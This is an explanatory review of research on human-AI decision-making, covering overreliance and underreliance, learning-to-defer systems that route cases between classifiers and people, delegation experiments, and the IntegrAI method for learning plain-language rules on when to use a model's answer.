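# Deciding when to defer to an AI model: learned rules, recommendations and dashboards for human-AI decisions

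## The choice between a person's judgment and a model's

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person sees a model's prediction or recommendation while making a decision. Doctors use models that estimate whether a patient will return to hospital within thirty days, and judges use models that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. People and models tend to make different mistakes, so together they could in principle decide more accurately than either does alone. For that to happen, each decision has to follow whichever of the two is more accurate on that kind of case.

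In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked paid online participants whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. Participants saw a model's answer, a box around any light it had detected, and its confidence score. They could press a button to accept the model's answer or give their own. The study introduced IntegrAI, a method that learns from data when people should use a model's answer and turns the result into rules in plain English. People working alone were right on 78.5% of the images and the model was right on 79.0%, so there was no obvious case for letting either one decide every image.

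### Who makes the decision

A designer can build a system in advance that assigns each image to either the person or the model to decide alone. Deferring means leaving the decision on a case to the other party, and researchers call training such a system "learning to defer."

The alternative is to let the person decide every case after seeing the model's answer and perhaps some advice on when to use it. The person defers to the model by accepting its answer. Mozannar and colleagues study this arrangement, which is also the most common one in experiments. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output.

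An assignment system does not depend on anyone's willingness to take advice, but it can only use the data it has. A doctor may know things that no health record contains, such as whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, *Beyond Accuracy*, 2019). A doctor who decides every case can use that knowledge, but can also dismiss the model's good advice or follow its bad advice. In some settings there is no choice to make, because law, ethics or safety concerns rule out full automation.

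### Reliance, augmentation and synergy

Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the answer when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses these definitions in a review of 22 experiments. Some researchers define overreliance more broadly. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also counts delegating a decision to a system that should not make it, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats that definition.

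Reliance in this sense is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. People can distrust a system and still have to use it. Ibrahim and colleagues link underreliance to overrating one's own ability or distrusting machines after seeing them err. They link overreliance partly to limited time and attention, since checking an answer can take more effort than a person has to spare.

Reliance is harder to measure than to define, because a person can agree with a model without relying on it if they would have given the same answer anyway. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then revise if they wished. People overrely when they switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and underrely when they keep a wrong answer despite correct advice. If the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong, and the person's final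 answer is also wrong, the usual definition counts this as overreliance, even though the advice may have had no effect.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines overreliance and underreliance in a way that handles this case better. It compares the AI's advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. Overreliance is trusting advice that is worse than one's own answer, and underreliance is passing up advice that is better. Mozannar and colleagues more simply measured how often participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer, which misses participants who were swayed by that answer but entered it by hand.

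Two further terms, augmentation and synergy, describe results rather than behavior. Suppose *H* is the accuracy of the person alone, *M* is the accuracy of the model alone and *T* is the accuracy of the person with the model's help. Augmentation means that *T* is greater than *H*. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that *T* is greater than both *H* and *M*.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that found augmentation on one task and synergy on another, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. That is augmentation by 14 points, but the AI alone would have done better. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is synergy because together they did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people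 who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves on it. The results fit that idea but do not establish it, because the two tasks differ in many other ways. The bird result is also not typical, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found augmentation but no synergy on average across experiments with generative AI.

Augmentation may be a sufficient standard where a person has to decide anyway. But where a model could acceptably decide alone, augmentation without synergy means that the person's involvement has reduced accuracy.

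### Why average accuracy is not enough

Before they started, participants in the traffic-light study saw a card with basic facts about the model, including average accuracy for the AI (78%) and for people (72%). Someone who knew only those two numbers would do best to accept every AI answer, and would therefore be no more accurate than the AI.

The card also listed the AI's accuracy on particular kinds of image: 90% on those with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. These figures vary widely around the average, but they were of limited use because a person who knew how many lights an image contained would already have the answer. The features a person could check beforehand only weakly predicted whether the AI would be right. It was right on 83% of images without cars, 75% of images in daytime or overcast weather, and 76% of images with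 few pedestrians. The card had no matching figures for people, so participants had to guess which kinds of image they could judge more accurately than the AI.

A person deciding whether to defer to an AI needs to know which of them is more likely to be right on that kind of case. Bansal and colleagues studied the part of this question that concerns the AI, and they call the division between the inputs a model gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". A person's mental model of the AI's errors is their idea of where this boundary lies. Where that idea is mistaken, the person will accept wrong answers or reject right ones.

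To see how people form such mental models, Bansal and colleagues built a game around a simulated assembly line. Online participants had to decide whether each passing object was defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, which participants could accept or replace by pressing a "compute" button that always gave the correct one. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while computing earned nothing. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80%. If Marvin is right in 80 rounds out of 100, a participant who always accepts gains 320 cents and loses 320, while one who knows which 20 answers to refuse ends with 320 cents.

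Marvin's mistakes followed a hidden pattern that participants had to discover from feedback. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One participant learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, but then lost money by following it on small blue ones. Most of this participant's wrong choices came before about round 45, by which time the participant had worked out the full pattern. Participants earned less when the pattern had two parts (such as red squares or small circles) than when it had one, and generally earned less when each object had more visible features.

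Participants had more trouble learning when to accept Marvin's answers if it also made mistakes outside the pattern. When Marvin made mistakes only inside the pattern, the share of participants choosing well rose with practice, even if some answers inside the pattern were correct. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects inside the pattern and 15% outside it, that share stayed close to half. The payoffs may partly explain this. Accepting an answer outside the pattern in that condition earned only 1 cent on average, so participants lost little by refusing. The experiments were also small, with 25 people per condition, and the analysis left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless work. This may have removed slow learners too, in which case real users would learn less well than these results suggest.

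Experiments show that two models with the same accuracy, or two versions of one model, can be very different to work with. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) found that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still make a human-AI team's results worse, if it brings new errors on cases where people had learned to trust the model. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), few studies have compared how different patterns of AI error affect teams.

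Marvin's users did not need to judge their own ability, because the compute button was never wrong. Outside the game, people also make mistakes. Mozannar and colleagues therefore describe a person's mental model as a function that assigns each case one of two actions, ignoring the AI or using its answer. The best function depends on where the AI makes mistakes and where the person does.

### A worked example

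Suppose that 1,000 cases fall into two regions, or groups of similar cases. Each region has one integration rule, which is an instruction to use or ignore the AI's answer for the cases in that region. The person is better in region A and the AI is better in region B, so the rule is to ignore the AI's answer in region A and use it in region B.

| | Cases | Person alone is right | AI alone is right | Right under the rule |
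|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 600 | 540 (90%) | 420 (70%) | 540 (person's answer) |
| Region B | 400 | 240 (60%) | 340 (85%) | 340 (AI's answer) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 760 (76%) | 880 (88%) |

Someone who looked only at the averages would ignore the AI and score 78%. Following the rule gives a score of 88%, ten points more than the person alone and twelve more than the AI alone, although neither has improved at the task.

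With this rule, the person still accepts 60 wrong answers from the AI in region B. The usual definition counts each one as overreliance, even though the person followed the best rule available for that region. Accepting a single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a person relies on an AI badly. If the person's errors and the AI's errors are independent within each region, the person would have been right on 36 of those 60 cases in region B, and the AI would have been right on 42 of the 60 cases that the person got wrong in region A. Someone who always knew which of the two was right would reach 95.8% accuracy. Smaller and better-chosen regions could bring the rule closer to that figure.

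Accuracy rises from 78% to 88% only if a method finds the regions and people understand and follow the rule. Finding the regions takes data on how both the person and the AI perform. If the method wrongly places 100 typical cases from region A in region B, the AI answers them at 70% accuracy instead of the person at 90%, and overall accuracy falls to 86%. Finding the regions correctly is the main problem for a system that assigns cases by itself.

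When a person decides every case, they also have to understand the rule well enough to recognize which region a case belongs to. Someone who applied the rule backwards would score 66%, well below what they would score by ignoring the AI. Milder confusion is common. In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues report, participants studied examples and then described the regions where a simulated AI model did well or badly. Only half of them described the regions accurately, and that half performed significantly better.

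People may also understand a rule but not follow it. Compliance is the share of cases in which people follow the recommendation. In region B, each ten-point increase in compliance moves 40 cases from the person to the AI and adds ten right answers, which raises overall accuracy by one point. A person who follows the rule in region A but in only half of region B would score 83%, assuming they depart from the rule at random. Someone who overrode the AI only when they could plainly see that it was wrong would do better than 88%.

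## Learning to defer: systems that assign each case

The worked example took its two regions as given, but a learning-to-defer system has to find such a division in data. It consists of a classifier, which produces an answer for each case, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask a person instead. For example, the classifier might report whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, while the rejector sends some X-rays to a radiologist.

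### The optimal rule

The system loss is the share of cases that end with a wrong answer, whoever gave it:

system loss = P(the classifier answers and is wrong) + P(the person answers and is wrong)

In the worked example, where following the rule gave 88% accuracy, the system loss was 0.12.

This loss is an average over cases, so a system that minimizes the chance of error on each case also minimizes the total. Let *x* be the information that the system has about a case, such as the X-ray image. If the classifier answers, its best choice is the most probable class, and its chance of error is one minus the probability of that class. If the person answers, the chance of error is one minus the person's chance of being right on cases that look like *x*. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that the optimal rejector hands the case to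 the person when

P(the person is right, given *x*) ≥ the highest class probability, given *x*

Suppose the most probable class has a probability of 0.55 and the person is right on 70% of similar cases. The classifier would be wrong with probability 0.45 and the person with probability 0.30, so the system should defer to the person. The designer may also add a penalty for using the person's time. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.2 of an error per case, the total for deferring is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is more than 0.45, so the classifier should keep the case. With any penalty below 0.15, the case would still go to the person.

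Older research on classifiers that can decline to answer, which goes back to Chow in the 1950s, assumes that every refusal carries the same penalty. Such a classifier refuses any case where its confidence falls below a fixed level. The optimal rejector instead compares the classifier's confidence with the person's chance of being right on that case. It keeps a case at 0.55 confidence if the person would be right only half the time, but hands over a case at 0.90 if the person would be right 97% of the time.

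A person may know things that *x* leaves out, so they may be right more often than even the best possible classifier. The rejector can learn in which kinds of cases this tends to happen, but it cannot identify the individual cases.

Designers can also limit the share of cases that go to people, since people have limited time. People should then get the cases where their advantage over the classifier is largest.

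### Training with a surrogate loss

The system loss is hard to minimize directly. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually changes none of the answers, so the number of errors stays the same and can't be used to choose the next adjustment. The best classifier also depends on which cases it will keep, and the best rejector depends on where the classifier goes wrong. Researchers therefore train the system on a surrogate loss, a smoother function whose minimum should lead to the same decisions.

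Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer in 2018 with a loss that treats the model and the person as a mixture of experts. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) report in *Who Should Predict?* that this loss proved hard to minimize in practice. In 2019, Raghu and colleagues proposed a simpler method. They trained a classifier in the usual way, trained a second model to predict whether the person would be right, and sent each case to the classifier or the person, whichever had the higher estimated chance of being right.

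A classifier trained in this way does not adapt to the person. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between classes. The person classifies every case in the larger group correctly. If the classifier is trained on all the cases, its line will probably separate the classes badly in both groups. If its training concentrates on the smaller group, it can do as well there as any classifier could, and the person can decide the rest.

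Mozannar and Sontag's own surrogate trains both parts together by treating "defer to the person" as one more class. The network gives a score to each ordinary class and to deferral. A function called softmax then converts the scores into positive shares, written *q*, that add up to one. The loss on a training case is

loss = −log *q*(correct class) − *s* × log *q*(defer)

where *s* is 1 if the person got that case right and 0 if not. The first term shrinks as the correct class gets a larger share. The second shrinks as deferral gets a larger share, and it counts only when the person was right. After training, the system defers to the person whenever deferral has at least as large a share as every ordinary class.

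The earlier numbers show why this leads to the optimal rule. Suppose two classes have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and the person is right 70% of the time. Over many such cases, the loss gives the classes weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and deferral a weight of 0.70. The loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these weights. Dividing each weight by the total, 1.70, gives shares of about 0.32, 0.26 and 0.41. Deferral has the largest share, so the case goes to the person.

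A more general version of the loss allows any set of penalties, including one for using the person's time. Designers can also give less weight to the classifier's errors on cases that the person gets right, so that training focuses on the other cases.

### Estimating the person's chance of being right

The softmax system can assign a case correctly and still badly misestimate the person's ability. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, traced this problem to the way softmax combines the scores. At the ideal solution, the person's chance of being right equals the deferral share divided by one minus that share. In the example, 0.41 divided by 0.59 is about 0.70. But softmax does not keep the deferral share below one half, and a share of 0.6 would imply that the person has a 150% chance of being right.

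In a simulation with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the simulated expert was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The system estimated the expert's chance of being right at above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Even after Verma and Nalisnick capped those estimates at 100%, the system's estimates differed from the expert's actual accuracy by 7.58 percentage points on average.

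Their alternative, called one-vs-all, replaces the single set of shares with separate yes-or-no questions. The network estimates the probability that each class is the correct answer, and another output estimates the probability that the person is right. In the example, the outputs would ideally be 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70. Each output has its own scale from zero to one, so no estimate can exceed 100%. The average gap in the CIFAR-10 simulation fell to 3.01 points. Accuracy was comparable or better on tasks including detecting hate speech and diagnosing skin lesions.

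A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated system estimates a 70% chance that the person is right, the person is right in about 70 out of 100 such cases. Calibration matters less if the system only has to assign cases, because the assignment depends on which score is highest. It matters more if a hospital wants to show doctors the estimated risk, or to add a penalty for using their time after training. A drawback of the one-vs-all method is that its class probabilities need not add up to one. Verma and Nalisnick warn that it may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

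### What the guarantees cover

Both surrogates are consistent, meaning that minimizing either one produces the optimal rule if data is unlimited and the network can represent any function. Consistency does not guarantee good results with limited data or a simple model. The method of Raghu and colleagues is also consistent, but it fails in the example with two groups because a straight line cannot represent the ideal classifier. Adjusting a surrogate can make it inconsistent. Verma and Nalisnick note that this happens to the softmax loss when a designer changes the weight on cases that the person gets right.

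Mozannar, Lang and colleagues built an artificial problem in which a linear classifier and a linear rejector, each dividing cases with a straight boundary, could together make no errors. The softmax and one-vs-all surrogates failed to find a good pair, as did the other earlier methods.

Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. For an ordinary linear classifier, if one with no errors exists, a computer can find it efficiently. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues prove that the same is not true for a classifier and rejector together. Even when a perfect linear pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss on a two-answer task. (The proof assumes that two classes of computational problem, NP and RP, are different, as most computer scientists believe.)

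In the proof, the person answers "no" to every case. The system then answers "yes" only if the rejector keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes", so the "yes" cases are those on the right side of two straight boundaries. Earlier work had shown that learning such a pair of boundaries is hard in general.

This result concerns the worst case, and many practical problems may be easier. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues offer two methods. The first finds the linear pair with the fewest errors on the training data by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program needs two yes-or-no variables for every training case, so this method works only for problems of moderate size.

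The other is a surrogate that is "realizable-consistent." If the chosen family of models contains a pair that makes no errors, minimizing this surrogate with enough data leads to such a pair. This guarantee holds for simple models, where ordinary consistency may not help. But it applies only if a perfect pair exists, which is unlikely in medicine, where the person and the model will sometimes both be wrong. It also does not ensure that training will reach the minimum.

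None of these methods explains why a particular case went to the person, which is one reason to look instead for regions of cases that people can understand.

### The data a rejector needs

A rejector is trained on cases that have both a correct answer and an answer from the person who may later receive such cases. The two answers have to come from different sources. For a chest X-ray, the correct answer might be the consensus of three radiologists, while the person's answer comes from a fourth who had no part in it. Each training case then takes the time of four specialists, which is one reason to use linear models, since they can learn from fewer cases. These models are often placed on top of a network already trained on other data.

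Researchers often simulate the person to avoid the cost, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. A simulated expert who is good at five classes and bad at the other five has strengths that depend only on the image's class, so a rejector can learn them easily. A real radiologist's accuracy might depend on image quality, training and the time of day, and some of this will not appear in the data. Results with simulated experts therefore show whether a method can find a pattern in someone's errors, but not whether real people's errors have such a pattern.

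The optimal rule extends to several people. Suppose the model's top probability is 0.55, a junior doctor is right 70% of the time and a senior doctor 80%. If only accuracy matters, the case goes to the senior doctor. If an error costs 1, the senior doctor's time costs 0.20 and the junior's costs 0.05, the expected costs are 0.45 for the model, 0.35 for the junior and 0.40 for the senior, so the case goes to the junior. In 2021, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi proposed a system that assigns cases among several people and a classifier, and learns about each person from their decisions.

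A new colleague is harder to handle because the system has no answers from them. If it treats them like the person it trained on, it may hand over the wrong cases. In the first example, someone who was right only 50% of the time would raise the chance of error from 45% to 50%. The newcomer could first answer test cases, but a useful estimate of their accuracy requires many. If their true accuracy on one kind of case is 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about ten percentage points after 20 answers and nearly five after 100. The system would need such an estimate for every kind of case on which people differ. New kinds of case pose a similar problem, because both the model's confidence and the record of the person's accuracy may no longer apply.

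### When an AI hands cases to people

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared having an AI delegate to people with having people delegate to an AI. They recruited 449 online participants and gave each 100 photographs, with ten possible labels per photograph. The AI, a Google image classifier, labelled 77% of the photographs correctly, and people working alone labelled about 72% correctly.

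When the AI assigned the photographs, it gave the participant every one on which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. The combination was right 87.0% of the time, ten percentage points more than the AI alone. Only three of the 146 pairings of the AI with a participant did worse than the AI alone. Always assigning the photograph to whichever party was right would have achieved 89.9%. The AI's rule came close although it used the same threshold for everyone and had no information about which photographs people found easy.

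Participants in the experiment labeled all 100 photographs, and Fügener and colleagues worked out afterwards what would have happened if the AI had kept some of them. The 87.0% therefore depends on the assumption that people do equally well on cases they know an AI has passed to them. Most research on learning to defer makes the same assumption, because it trains and tests systems on answers people gave with no AI involved.

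The same method gave encouraging results in a further experiment, in which Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of the photographs. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, and people working alone were right 48% of the time. Handing people the photographs on which the AI's confidence was below 50% would have raised accuracy to about 63%. The researchers found this threshold by trying many on the same data, but every threshold below 95% gave higher accuracy than either the AI or people alone.

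*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 196 online participants labeled photographs. An AI that had learned from earlier human answers chose the photographs for two of the three groups, delegating a photograph when its estimate of the person's confidence was higher than its own confidence. Only one of these two groups knew that the AI had chosen their photographs. The third group labeled photographs picked at random. Both groups with delegated photographs were more accurate than the third and more satisfied with the task. Together with the AI, they also did better than either the AI or people alone.

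Their accuracy was higher partly because the AI had picked photographs that people were likely to get right. Comparing the two delegated groups is a better test of whether delegation changes behavior, and Hemmer and colleagues found no difference in accuracy or satisfaction between them. They attribute the gains to the photographs, which gave participants more confidence in their ability.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that a message about deferral can change people's answers. Participants decided whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. On the full collection of photographs, an AI was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%. The researchers set the AI to defer on the 1% of photographs where its score fell in an uncertain middle range. They estimated that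 people would need at most about three hours a month to check these, compared with 302 hours to check every photograph.

They then showed 80 of the deferred photographs to each of 198 online participants. The photographs came with no message, with a notice that the AI had deferred, with the AI's prediction, or with both. Participants were right on 58.4% of photographs with no message and 61.9% of those with only the notice. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led participants to expect a hard photograph and concentrate, though they did not test this. Improving accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on 1% of the photographs would raise the whole system's accuracy by only about 0.04 points.

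The AI's prediction made people less accurate overall. Compared with no message, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those the AI got wrong. The same photographs tended to be difficult for both people and the AI. Where the AI was right, most participants already agreed with it, so its prediction could not help much.

The size of the overall loss depends on how Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs. They chose them so that the AI was wrong on exactly half, which gives an average loss of 1.8 points. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the photographs on which it deferred, and at that rate the average loss would be about 0.7 points. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the results to hold for every data set or for people with more expertise.

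A similar notice had a harmful effect in an experiment with 259 clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) note that researchers now call an AI's deferral to clinicians a "first-class safety mechanism." To test deferral, they gave each clinician nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, each with its own treatment. Clinicians decided the first three cases alone.

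For the other six cases, one randomly chosen group saw the AI's predictions for all three diseases. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, so the rejector was far better than any real one would be. The results for the hidden predictions were as follows.

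| | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatments (false positives) | Missed treatments (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Clinician sees the AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Clinician sees that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their earlier level. But clinicians still missed treatments about as often as when they saw the wrong predictions, a statistically significant increase over working alone. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. They had tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent. Clinicians may also have focused on the diseases with predictions and paid less attention to the others.

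Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of the difference from working alone. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used an AI tool at work and by two points among the rest, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

The results may differ from those of the Serengeti experiment because the tasks were structured differently. Participants in that experiment made one decision about each photograph, whereas the clinicians made three about each patient and often saw the AI's prediction for some of those decisions. A message about one disease could therefore affect how they interpreted the others.

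The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it changes which cases the system should hand to clinicians. A rejector trained on clinicians working alone would use 62% as their accuracy, so it would hand over a case on which the model had a 58% chance of being right. Clinicians who saw that the AI had deferred would then be right only 55% of the time, less often than the model. Designers can avoid this error by collecting human answers under the conditions in which people will later receive the cases.

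### When people hand cases to an AI

People did much worse than the AI when they assigned the cases. In the first experiment by Fügener and colleagues, 154 participants could press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI. They did not see its answer, but they knew its average accuracy and earned money for every correct label, whether they or the AI supplied it. They were right on 74.0% of the photographs, not significantly better than people without the button and worse than the AI alone.

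A second experiment, with 453 participants, investigated the reason. Participants rated how certain they were of each label on a scale from one to four. One group delegated photographs to the AI as they wished, a second was advised to delegate unless they were completely certain, and for a third the system delegated every photograph rated below four. The first group delegated 13% of the photographs and the other two about a third, so people were willing to use the AI once they had a rule. Accuracy rose much less, from 74.8% in the first group to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. Neither of those last two figures differed significantly from the AI's 77% on its own.

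The participants' certainty ratings partly predicted their accuracy. In the group that delegated freely, people correctly labeled 87% of the photographs they kept and rated four, but only 43% of those they kept and rated one. The ratings worked well for easy photographs, but among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, average certainty had almost no relation to difficulty. People were as likely to keep one of these harder photographs when most people got it wrong as when a majority got it right. Fügener and colleagues conclude that participants lacked "metaknowledge," an accurate sense of what they did and did not know.

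Seeing the correct answers did not help in a later experiment with 289 participants. Half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after every photograph. They delegated 12.4% of the photographs and were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 12.0% and 53.4% for the other half. Both accuracy figures are about 20 percentage points below those in the earlier experiments with the same task, which suggests that many participants were not trying hard. More attentive people might learn from such feedback.

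## Finding the regions where the person or the model does better

People's certainty can be a poor guide on hard cases, so a rule about when to use an AI can instead be based on the case itself, such as "ignore the AI's answer on highways at night." To find such rules, IntegrAI searches past cases for regions where people should change how they use the AI.

### The integration function and its data

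Mozannar and colleagues describe the choice on each case with an integration function, *R*(*x*, *a*), where *x* is the information the AI has about the case and *a* is the AI's advice. The function has three possible values:

- *R* = 0 means ignoring the AI, so the decision is the answer the person would give alone.
- *R* = 1 means using the AI, so the decision is the AI's answer.
- *R* = 2 means collaborating, so the decision is the person's answer after considering the AI's advice.

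IntegrAI chooses only between 0 and 1, which keeps the learning problem simple because the training data already contain the answer each choice would produce. Predicting the result of collaboration would require a model of how advice changes people's answers.

For each training case, IntegrAI needs the case itself, the correct answer, the answer a person gave without the AI, and a record of whether a person used the AI's answer when it was available. The last item measures prior reliance, which is how people use the AI before they receive any training or recommendations. The traffic-light study measured it by whether participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer. The AI must not have been trained on these cases, because it would then look more accurate than it is and the rules would recommend using it too often.

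Mozannar and colleagues use regions so that people can understand the rules for when to use the AI, although a learning-to-defer system might make this choice more accurately. Each region has a test for whether a case belongs to it, one action (use or ignore the AI), and a description in words.

### Drawing a region

IntegrAI first converts each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. For images it uses CLIP, a model that gives a photograph and a matching caption similar embeddings, so images that lie close together should fit a common description.

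A region is a ball in this space, with a center *c*, a radius γ and a weight *w* for each dimension. A case belongs to the region if its weighted distance from the center is less than the radius:

√( Σⱼ [*w*ⱼ (*z*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ)]² ) < γ

Here *z* is the case's embedding together with the AI's answer. A large weight on a dimension of *z* makes the region narrow along that dimension, and a weight of zero makes the dimension irrelevant. If the AI's answer has a large weight, for example, the region may contain only images in which the AI reported a traffic light. A rule can therefore depend on the AI's answer as well as the scene.

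### Gain over prior reliance

A rule is useful only if it changes what people do. If people already use the AI's answer on most night-time images, a rule telling them to do so will gain little, however good the AI is at night. IntegrAI therefore measures each region *N* by its gain over prior reliance:

*G*(*N*, *R*, *R*₀) = Σ (over cases *i* in *N*) [ ℓ(*y*ᵢ, decision under *R*₀) − ℓ(*y*ᵢ, decision under *R*) ]

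*R*₀ is prior reliance, *R* is the new set of rules, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so the gain is the number of errors that the rules remove.

Suppose a region has 100 cases. People are wrong on 35 under their prior reliance on the AI, and would be wrong on 38 working alone. The AI is wrong on 20. The rule "use the AI" gains 35 − 20 = 15 correct decisions. The rule "ignore the AI" gains 35 − 38 = −3, because people would lose the benefit of the times they already used the AI. IntegrAI would therefore choose "use the AI". The calculation assumes that people always follow the rule.

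### Limits on size and agreement

The search also has to keep regions suitable for teaching. For a data set of *n* cases, IntegrAI looks for the center, weights, radius and action *r* that

maximize Σ (over cases *i* in *N*) *g*ᵢ(*r*)

subject to two limits:

- β_min ≤ (number of cases in *N*) / *n* ≤ β_max
- (number of cases in *N* whose best action is *r*) / (number of cases in *N*) ≥ α

where *g*ᵢ(*r*) is the gain on case *i* from taking action *r*. The first limit controls the region's size. The second requires that a large enough share of its cases agree with its rule. (Mozannar and colleagues also write the second limit as a share of the whole data set. That cannot be what they intend, because one of their tests uses α = 0.8 with regions of at most 20% of the data.)

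The agreement limit has a weakness because of how IntegrAI labels the best action on each case. The label is "use the AI" only if the person is wrong and the AI is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the choice makes no difference, but the label is still "ignore the AI." Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 cases. At most 20 can have the label "use the AI," even if the AI is right on all 100. A "use the AI" rule covering all 100 cases could therefore reach at most 20% agreement, while an "ignore the AI" rule would reach at least 80%.

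The region with a gain of 15 has the same problem. Suppose the person and the AI are both wrong on 10 of its cases. The person alone is then wrong on another 28, and the AI alone on another 10. Only 28% of the cases agree with "use the AI," although that is clearly the better rule. Counting only the 38 cases where exactly one of the two is right would give 74% agreement, which is a fairer measure of how consistent the region is.

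In practice the limits are less strict than in the formula. Like a surrogate loss, IntegrAI replaces an abrupt change, the edge of the ball, with a smooth one. It also turns the limits into penalties, so a region can break a limit if its gain is large enough. In their main test of accuracy, Mozannar and colleagues set α to zero, which removes the agreement limit.

They describe an alternative search that applies the limits exactly. It takes each training case in turn as a possible center, adds the other cases in order of distance, and keeps the radius with the largest gain among those that satisfy the limits. This version cannot learn weights, and each region must take its action from the case at its center.

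### Adding regions one at a time

IntegrAI starts with no regions, so people's decisions at first follow their prior reliance on the AI. In each round, it finds one candidate region for using the AI and one for ignoring it. It starts the search from many typical cases, because a search from a single point can get stuck on a poor region. It then adds the candidate that removes more errors, as long as it removes at least a set minimum.

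The next round measures gains against the updated rules. If a case is already in a "use the AI" region, including it in a second one adds no gain. Later regions therefore tend to cover cases that the existing rules handle badly. The method is greedy, meaning that it adds the best available region in each round and never revises earlier ones, so ten regions found this way may not be the best possible ten.

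When a new case falls into several regions, IntegrAI takes a majority vote. If two regions are marked for using the AI and one for ignoring it, IntegrAI recommends using it. If a case is outside every region, IntegrAI falls back on prior reliance, which means a live user decides as they would have without any rule.

### Tests on stored data

Mozannar and colleagues compared IntegrAI with three other ways of finding regions. DOMINO, published by Eyuboglu and colleagues in 2021, uses a statistical mixture model to find groups of cases on which an AI makes errors. K-means divides the embeddings into clusters around a set number of centers, without considering errors. The double-greedy algorithm comes from the earlier onboarding study in which participants described the regions themselves. The researchers assigned each region from these methods the action that produced fewer errors.

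They found the regions on 70% of each data set and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this with five random splits. The table shows the share of decisions that would be wrong if people followed every rule, with ten regions.

| | Road images | Exam questions | Sentiment of short texts | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntegrAI | 17.8% | 45.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| DOMINO | 18.9% | 48.1% | 20.0% | 22.7% |
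| K-means | 19.0% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Double-greedy | 18.9% | 46.1% | 20.0% | 23.8% |

IntegrAI had a clear advantage only on road images, where it made about one fewer error per 100 cases than the other methods. It tied with K-means on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On sentiment, it did slightly worse than all three other methods, though the difference is within the margin of error.

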